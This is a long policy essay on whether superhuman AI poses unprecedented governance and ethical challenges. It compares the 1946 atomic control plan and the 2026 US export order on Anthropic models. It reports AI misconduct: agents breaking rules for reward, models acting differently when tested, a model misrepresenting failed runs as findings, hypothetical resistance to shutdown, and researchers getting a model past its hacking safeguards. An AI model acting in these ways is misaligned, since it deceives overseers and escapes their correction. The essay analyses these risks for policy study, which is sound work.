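# Whether AI that surpasses human cognition poses unprecedented challenges to global governance and ethics

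## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many philosophers, AI researchers and officials believe that machines able to match or exceed human thought would create unprecedented problems for global governance and ethics. This claim has two parts. The first is a prediction that the treaties, agencies and habits of cooperation states use to manage shared dangers would come under strain or fail. The second is that "delegated judgement", meaning handing a machine a decision that requires weighing reasons, may raise ethical questions that no earlier tool did.

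Either idea could be true without the other. If a court let an obedient, thoroughly tested machine sentence offenders, this would not strain any treaty, but many people would still ask whether a machine should be allowed to do it. Two governments could also end up in an unintended war over AI without having delegated any decisions to it.

*Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, by the Geneva-based philosopher and strategist Nayef Al-Rodhan, makes a strong form of the claim about both governance and ethics. Al-Rodhan warns that self-improving AI could upset the balance of power faster than people can respond, and that deterrence and military command may be inadequate against it. He also fears that once people treat human judgement as inferior to machine optimisation, moral reasoning will lose its role. The essay offers very little evidence from past institutions, so it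 is more useful as a statement of the claim than as support for it.

Two terms need fixing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all of them. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is a much wider use.)

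There is no world government, so "global governance" refers to the treaties states sign, the bodies they set up under the United Nations (UN), and the informal understandings they reach that no court could enforce. Treaties bind only the states that join and mostly leave enforcement to the members. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) also counts the norms and arrangements that come from technology firms, investors and campaign groups. This wider sense is hard to avoid with AI because companies build the systems.

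The UN's work on AI shows how limited these governance arrangements can be. In July 2026, a panel of 40 independent scientists and experts published its first assessment, and governments met in Geneva a few days later to discuss it. The panel provides evidence but does not make rules. According to the United Nations (2026) summary, the panel also found that good rules must be based on science, but that governments that wait for the science to settle may miss their chance to act.

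### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper deals with how a machine might represent meaning and recall information, and none of its section headings concerns government.

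Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described how the explosion could go badly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* retells one of his examples, in which someone asks an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human direction, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The agent turns the solar system into computing hardware because more computing power helps with the proof. The goal is harmless, but the agent's ability to pursue it causes the damage.

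Bostrom then worked with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on what would follow for policy, assuming that superintelligence is coming. Their method tries to avoid taking sides between ideologies. Suppose a person gives some weight *X* to economic equality today. They ask how the special circumstances *Y* that they expect around superintelligence should change that weight, and write the new weight as a function *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*). This lets them ask whether equality should matter more or less than it does now without settling how much it should matter. For instance, a state that became extremely rich could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, so giving 0.1% rather than nothing would matter far more than giving 10% rather than 1%.

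This exercise yields twelve desiderata. The ones about process bear most directly on global governance: decision-makers who understand the technology, institutions that can change their norms, and a capacity for fast and decisive action worldwide. Bostrom and colleagues also accept, in place of speed, a capacity to slow the technology until slower institutions can cope. The strain depends on how fast AI moves relative to the institutions around it, so governments could in principle either slow AI or make institutions faster.

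The same paper contains some of the clearest material on the ethical half of the claim. Consent makes many acts permissible that would otherwise be wrong. But if someone built a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's agreement would no longer show much about whether an act was permissible. The law might then have to protect ordinary adults as it now protects children, perhaps by giving each an AI adviser. No such machine exists, though Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans, which is a step towards a super-persuader but still far from one.

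People value political participation partly because it brings more information to a decision, and partly because voting makes rulers consider many people's interests. A superintelligence might gather that information and weigh those interests without consulting anyone. Taking part would still have value for its own sake, and there would still be a question of legitimacy, which is whether the superintelligence has the right to decide, even if it decides well.

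### Four arguments for strain

The most common argument for the claim is speed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that states usually need years or decades to design and put in place well-considered rules. Legislators who hurry tend to write bad ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI could deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. It also reports the sceptics' answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

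Another argument rests on the capability gap, the difference in ability between an AI system and the people who oversee it. A minister who cannot follow a technical argument already has to treat AI as a black box and choose between experts who disagree. With superintelligence, the experts would be unable to follow as well. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence that is determined to resist with small children trying to control an adult. Current systems already show a mild form of this problem, because the most capable models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. The worst outcome is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

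Power could also become concentrated among very few people. Machines that replaced most paid work would shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. Automated surveillance and policing could free a regime from its dependence on soldiers, officials and the public. The first developer of superintelligence might also gain a lead that nobody could challenge. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that extreme concentration is more likely in these circumstances than in familiar ones, and they admit that they cannot fully justify even that claim.

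Competition between states makes the other three worse. A government afraid of falling behind has a reason to skimp on safety and to refuse delay. It also has trouble judging its rival's strength, because AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two states could each enter a war expecting to win. How much of this is happening is disputed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China has properly begun, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would keep nuclear deterrents intact even against superintelligence. They worry that talk of a race could start one.

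### What AI could and could not do in late 2026

These arguments are mostly about machines that nobody has built. How near the existing ones come depends heavily on the task.

AI has surpassed nearly everyone at mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it within a day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians and AI have solved since September. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than one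 OpenAI had published in September. Alpöge chose the promising approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but he says Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Just a week before the proof's release, forecasters expected one in 2035, according to a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

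Exam results show a similar pattern. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, both using tools, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, the University of Sydney (2026) notes that 41% of the questions are in mathematics. The exam therefore favours what AI does best and provides almost no evidence about skills such as managing a project.

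The best AI models still fall short at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own working week, such as planning a study or designing a graphic, and grades the results by the standard it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two best models averaged 65%, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs could not return an answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under study. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Claude could do it.

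In the next round, in November, Epoch tested six newer models, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, so its test should not be given too much weight by itself, but studies of AI's ability to do research point the same way. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique comparable to one that humans had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. In another study, 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks doing research of their own choosing. Their papers were more rigorous than human ones, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers (Times Higher Education, *Society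 of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*).

The gap is narrowing fast on some tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or jagged AGI, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He means that it is as good as most experts at much of what people do on a computer but well behind them in some areas.

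Because AI's abilities are jagged, there will probably be no single day on which machines exceed human cognition. An institution's staff check calculations, read other governments' intentions, bargain, and decide what is fair. AI has overtaken people at some of these tasks but not others, so an institution may struggle with one part of its work while the rest continues as before. Researchers can therefore start testing the claim about governance now by looking for strain where AI is already ahead. This evidence is not a test of full superintelligence, and drawing conclusions about superintelligence from it requires extrapolation.

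### Three senses of "unprecedented"

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the challenges are unprecedented, because the word can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Bostrom and colleagues come close to separating these meanings when they describe challenges that are unique to superintelligence or that arise with it "in unusual ways or to unusual degrees".

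The weakest claim is that the difficulty is *larger in degree*. Technology has developed faster than treaties before, and with AI the gap may be wider. Supporting this claim requires measuring both the older lag and the newer one. A difficulty can also be *new in combination*. States have dealt with secret programmes, with powerful private companies and with technologies of both civil and military use, but perhaps never with all of these at once in something that improves by the month. Since every event in history is a new combination of something, this claim is significant only if the elements interact, so that a remedy that worked against each one alone fails against them together.

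The strongest claim is that the difficulty is *new in kind*, meaning that no earlier case resembles it in the respect that matters. Rendall and colleagues make this claim about only one danger, losing control of the future to agents far more intelligent than people. They write that the dangers of being overtaken by a rival and provoking a war are familiar from past arms races. One good historical parallel would refute a claim that something is new in kind. The obvious candidates are rulers who depended on advisers, armies or companies that they did not understand and could not easily dismiss. How good these parallels are depends on how much it matters that those they depended on were human, with human limits and a human stake in the outcome.

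### Four questions for the cases

The evidence has to come from particular institutions, starting with the attempt to control atomic energy in 1946 and ending with the disputes of autumn 2026. Four questions help to interpret each case. Which human ability did the institution rely on, perhaps without anyone noticing? Did that ability fail? Is there an older parallel? How did people try to fix the problem?

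The Riemann proof is a small example. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million for a proof, and its president, Martin Bridson, has said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has yet to decide whether Alpöge should receive the money. Mathematics has long relied on people being able to read and understand a proof, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands this one. A similar problem arose in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer search too long for anyone to check by hand, and mathematicians argued for years about whether to accept the proof.

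The remedy in 2026 was software verification, which checks a result without relying on trust in whoever produced it, and it took a day. It restored confidence that the theorem is true but did not help people understand it. Whether that is enough depends on why the institution needed the human ability. A prize committee can wait for people to understand a result, but an inspectorate or a military command may not have time.

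## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

People who want governments to control AI most often cite atomic energy as the precedent. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built huge nuclear arsenals.

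Some scientists wanted international control before the first bomb was ready. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met President Roosevelt and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations. Bohr thought he had made an impression, but the meeting mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) tell this story in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

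In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second most senior official, which handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. Its physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. In under eight weeks they finished what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

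### Why inspection would not be enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously abandoned the obvious approach, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners intended. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and few able people would want such a dreary job. Fear that a neighbour was cheating would also give each nation a reason to cheat.

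The report's most interesting objection is that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. The controlling agency would therefore have to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it, and an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind. This is an early description of a capability gap, although the consultants were thinking of one between two groups of people.

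The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power generation. A uranium mine opened by anyone else would be a warning in itself, without proof of what the uranium was for. The Authority's research would also attract good scientists, who would keep it at the front of the field.

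The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits of it being rare. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

The plan also relied on the mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another isotope, leaving it useful for power but not for bombs. The consultants conceded that a nation could reverse the process with a large effort. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative fix that history has not borne out. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and served on Acheson's committee.

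The designers planned for the possibility that the Authority would collapse. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, with little more than a token guard on each. A government could easily seize the ones on its own soil, but everyone would notice, and the other powers would be at no great disadvantage because they would have similar plants on theirs. The Authority therefore did not have to be strong enough to prevent seizures.

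### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946 at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which governments had created that January to study the problem. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter lets any of the Security Council's five permanent members veto punishment. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

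Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted an early survey of uranium supplies. The United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system worked. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought this unfair. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secret progress towards a bomb and its secret uranium reserves. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

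The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that put the same steps in the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone had a reliable way to check on the Soviet Union. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the next six months.

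On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Australian Delegation to the United Nations, 1946). Gromyko objected that the report amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should come first. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the New York Herald Tribune, called the result a historic agreement. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952.

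### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. The hardest problem was that monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Soviet leaders could reasonably fear this. Several US generals favoured a preventive attack during the years of the American nuclear monopoly, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too at one point, according to someone who heard him speak.

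Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin committed himself fully to building a bomb after August 1945. The documents in University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. In 1948 Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had already given up hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda.

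Secrecy made matters worse because it kept American officials from knowing how few bombs they had. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Truman learned how small the stockpile was only in 1947, and was visibly shocked.

The veto dominated the public argument but probably mattered least. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could go to war with it whether or not it had a Security Council veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that after Baruch's speech, delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic."

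The plan relied on people at the Authority understanding the technology as well as any cheat. Nobody found out whether they could, because the plan failed much earlier, when two governments could not trust each other enough to start. That failure shows that human rivals can fail to control a dangerous technology without any superhuman machine being involved, so a similar failure over AI would not be unprecedented. But it doesn't show whether a working inspectorate can keep up with a fast-moving field. It is also a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

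### What states built instead

Governments later settled for much less. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. It owns no mines and runs no power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made these checks compulsory for member states without nuclear weapons, which make up most of the world. Those states also promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they gained access to civilian technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

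Safeguards are mostly a form of bookkeeping. A plant declares how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. At the end of each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors ask whether error can explain the gap and how the gap compares with the amount needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Large plants are the hardest to check. If a factory processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

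The superpowers also reached agreements that required little trust. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought them close to nuclear war, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", in 1963. It is a precedent for the AI incident channel that the United States and China discussed in 2026. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced caps on some missiles in 1972. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, acknowledges that SALT did not really shrink the arsenals but argues that it prepared the way for treaties that went further.

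The record since then is much better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The failures are serious too. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all built bombs. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, since many countries went without nuclear weapons because an ally protected them or they saw no need for a bomb.

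The consultants of 1946 were too pessimistic about inspection. They thought a system that left dangerous plants under national control and relied on inspectors could not provide security. The world has had roughly that system for over half a century. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors for the whole world, about as many as the consultants wanted for one plant. I suspect it can manage with so few mainly because most of the states it inspects do not want a bomb, and less because its inspectors are better.

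Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the related lesson that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for superintelligence than one powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this, as long as partial enforcement is good enough. A few extra nuclear powers have not so far led to catastrophe, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would, a system with the IAEA's success rate would not be sufficient.

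### Where AI differs from uranium

Safeguards work because nuclear material is scarce and measurable. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the best chips, so governments could in principle track them. Proposals to limit training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) depend on this tracking. However, the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Controlling AI would then involve a problem that the consultants of 1946 were relieved not to face, a dangerous ingredient as common as clay.

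Another difference is that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expected these companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments did. They may have underestimated governments, which can license companies, restrict their exports or take them over. But an agreement between two governments would still have to bind firms that have a great deal of money at stake and often understand the technology better than the negotiators.

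Civilian use makes AI harder to give up. In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry, so an international authority could have taken over the dangerous plants without closing anything that ordinary people relied on. AI is already used throughout the economy. Its safe uses are also harder to separate from its dangerous ones, because a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may help someone else design a poison. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. This resembles the hope for denatured uranium and has a similar weakness, since people who obtain a copy of a model can often remove the training at modest cost.

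The ability to copy AI models undermines the 1946 design most directly. If a government had seized one of the Authority's plants, other governments would have known, and it would have gained only that one plant. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed, and can then run as many copies as the available hardware allows. The 1946 plan spread the technology among nations to create a balance, but doing the same with AI would give thieves more places to steal it from.

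Zaidi and Dafoe add that the advantage from building more nuclear weapons eventually plateaus. Once a state can destroy its enemy even after suffering a first strike, it gains little from more warheads, so both sides can accept a cap. Writing in 2021, they saw no obvious plateau for AI. A government that believes a slightly better system could be decisive has little reason to accept any fixed limit.

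These differences are strong reasons not to use nuclear control as a blueprint for AI, but other differences make AI easier to deal with. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know more about each other and have less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did. They also suggest that a fair bargain would have been easier to find in 1946 if the two sides had been closer in strength, as the United States and China are in AI. Rendall and colleagues think that advanced AI, unlike uranium, might help states monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments.

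### Two familiar dangers and a new one

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: defeat by a rival, war, and loss of control. They describe the first two as familiar and only loss of control as new.

The history of the 1940s supports Rendall and colleagues about rivals and war. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb but lost it within about four years, with spies speeding up the Soviet project. In 2024 the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States race ahead and then use its lead to negotiate a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that Washington might not use the lead for safety. The atomic precedent is also discouraging, because James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, turned towards cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain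 with the Soviets. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would be worth far more than seven bombs. He may be right, but that would also give the other side more reason to act early.

War over AI would have familiar causes too. Those who called for preventive attack in the 1940s feared a shift in power, and a race to superintelligence would create the same fear. It could also push states to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that war would follow, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading powers have nuclear weapons. They worry more about a case in which one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change in the balance of power.

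Rendall and colleagues begin their argument about loss of control with how developers train AI. Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so developers may not know which goal they have instilled. The goal need not be hostile, as in Bostrom's example of the Riemann hypothesis. Being switched off would thwart almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to resist control. A race makes this more likely because it takes time and money away from safety research. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents knowingly broke rules to gain reward, as early signs of the problem.

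The likelihood of the worst outcome is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Fearon, who doubts that AI threatens nuclear deterrence, asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and cite viruses before modern medicine. I think this is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss the danger, but it doesn't help us estimate its size.

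Loss of control is new in kind only if no earlier case closely resembles it. Germs copy themselves and evolve resistance to drugs but do not make plans, while armies that overthrew their rulers made plans but had human limits. Neither case involves something that copies itself, makes plans and is much more capable than everyone trying to stop it.

The difference matters especially for arms control. The 1946 consultants required a controller at least as inventive as the evader. This was reasonable because both would be human and the Authority could hire physicists as good as anyone's. No human agency could meet that standard against a superintelligence. It might use other AI systems as inspectors, but then someone would have to check those. A capable AI system might also help to conceal itself, which uranium could not do. I therefore think Rendall and colleagues are right that a superintelligence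 would be a new kind of danger, if someone builds one.

Governments do not necessarily face a wholly new task. Rendall and colleagues themselves say that the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence would come before it became one. At that stage, companies and governments would need to be restrained, and the obstacles would be the ones Baruch and Gromyko met: who goes first, who may inspect whose facilities, and what happens to violators. Convincing officials of the danger is harder than in 1946, when all the negotiators knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. The case that humans could lose control of AI still rests largely on theory, and officials may not accept it until it is too late.

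The risk of losing control of AI might give rivals a common interest that the bomb did not. No country would benefit if another country's superintelligence escaped, whereas the United States had nothing to gain from a Soviet bomb that worked well. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries similarly share methods for keeping AI under control, which a government could start doing without waiting for a treaty.

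## The US order that withdrew two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used a trade law to bar foreigners from two of the world's most capable AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Their developer, Anthropic, could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Unlike the atomic plan of 1946, this control took effect within hours, because the government could impose it on one company without anyone else's agreement.

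### How Mythos led to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how an attacker could exploit them. In early tests it found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, in all the major kinds of operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, according to The Next Web (2026). Many skilled programmers had read OpenBSD's code over those years without noticing it. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes findings by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others that confirmed the model's abilities. People could still check the flaws Mythos pointed out, so its advantage over them was in finding flaws.

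Attackers and defenders both want to know about such flaws. Anthropic therefore gave vetted companies and agencies access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers could exploit it.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret US networks, uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), that part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

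On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, which made it refuse many requests related to hacking.

Two days later Senator Mark Warner told a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, later wrote in Persuasion that Rudd had "confirmed" it, but the public source is Warner's account of what Rudd told him. An unnamed official gave a milder version to the Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, saying that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test with intelligence agencies, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*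 reports that Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, said he should have added caveats and that it would be a mistake to take the words literally. The milder version is still alarming, but it describes an authorised test rather than a break-in by outsiders.

### What the Commerce Department ordered

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The government did not publish it, but journalists obtained copies. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the main requirement, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country is a "deemed export", so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.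 The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The letter left Americans free to use both models. They lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has often sent such "is informed" letters to semiconductor firms about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the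 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, regardless of how they intended to use the model.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The model stays on the company's servers, and the user receives only its answers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

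### Whether the danger justified the order

Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate trigger was that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. A White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate, a remark that the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the order, arguing that it kept China and other adversaries away from models whose safeguards could be removed.

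There is a good argument for acting first and investigating later. The government could reverse a mistaken shutdown within weeks, as it did, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or power grid. Legislation would also have taken far longer than the order.

Anthropic replied that the evidence was weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the order denied attackers very little. However, Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a "universal" way past the safeguards, which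 would unlock many more of the model's capabilities. The government's worry was therefore reasonable, even if this demonstration did little to support it.

The department published neither its evidence nor its standard, so outsiders could not settle the matter. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked the department what tests it had run and whether it had held other companies' models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

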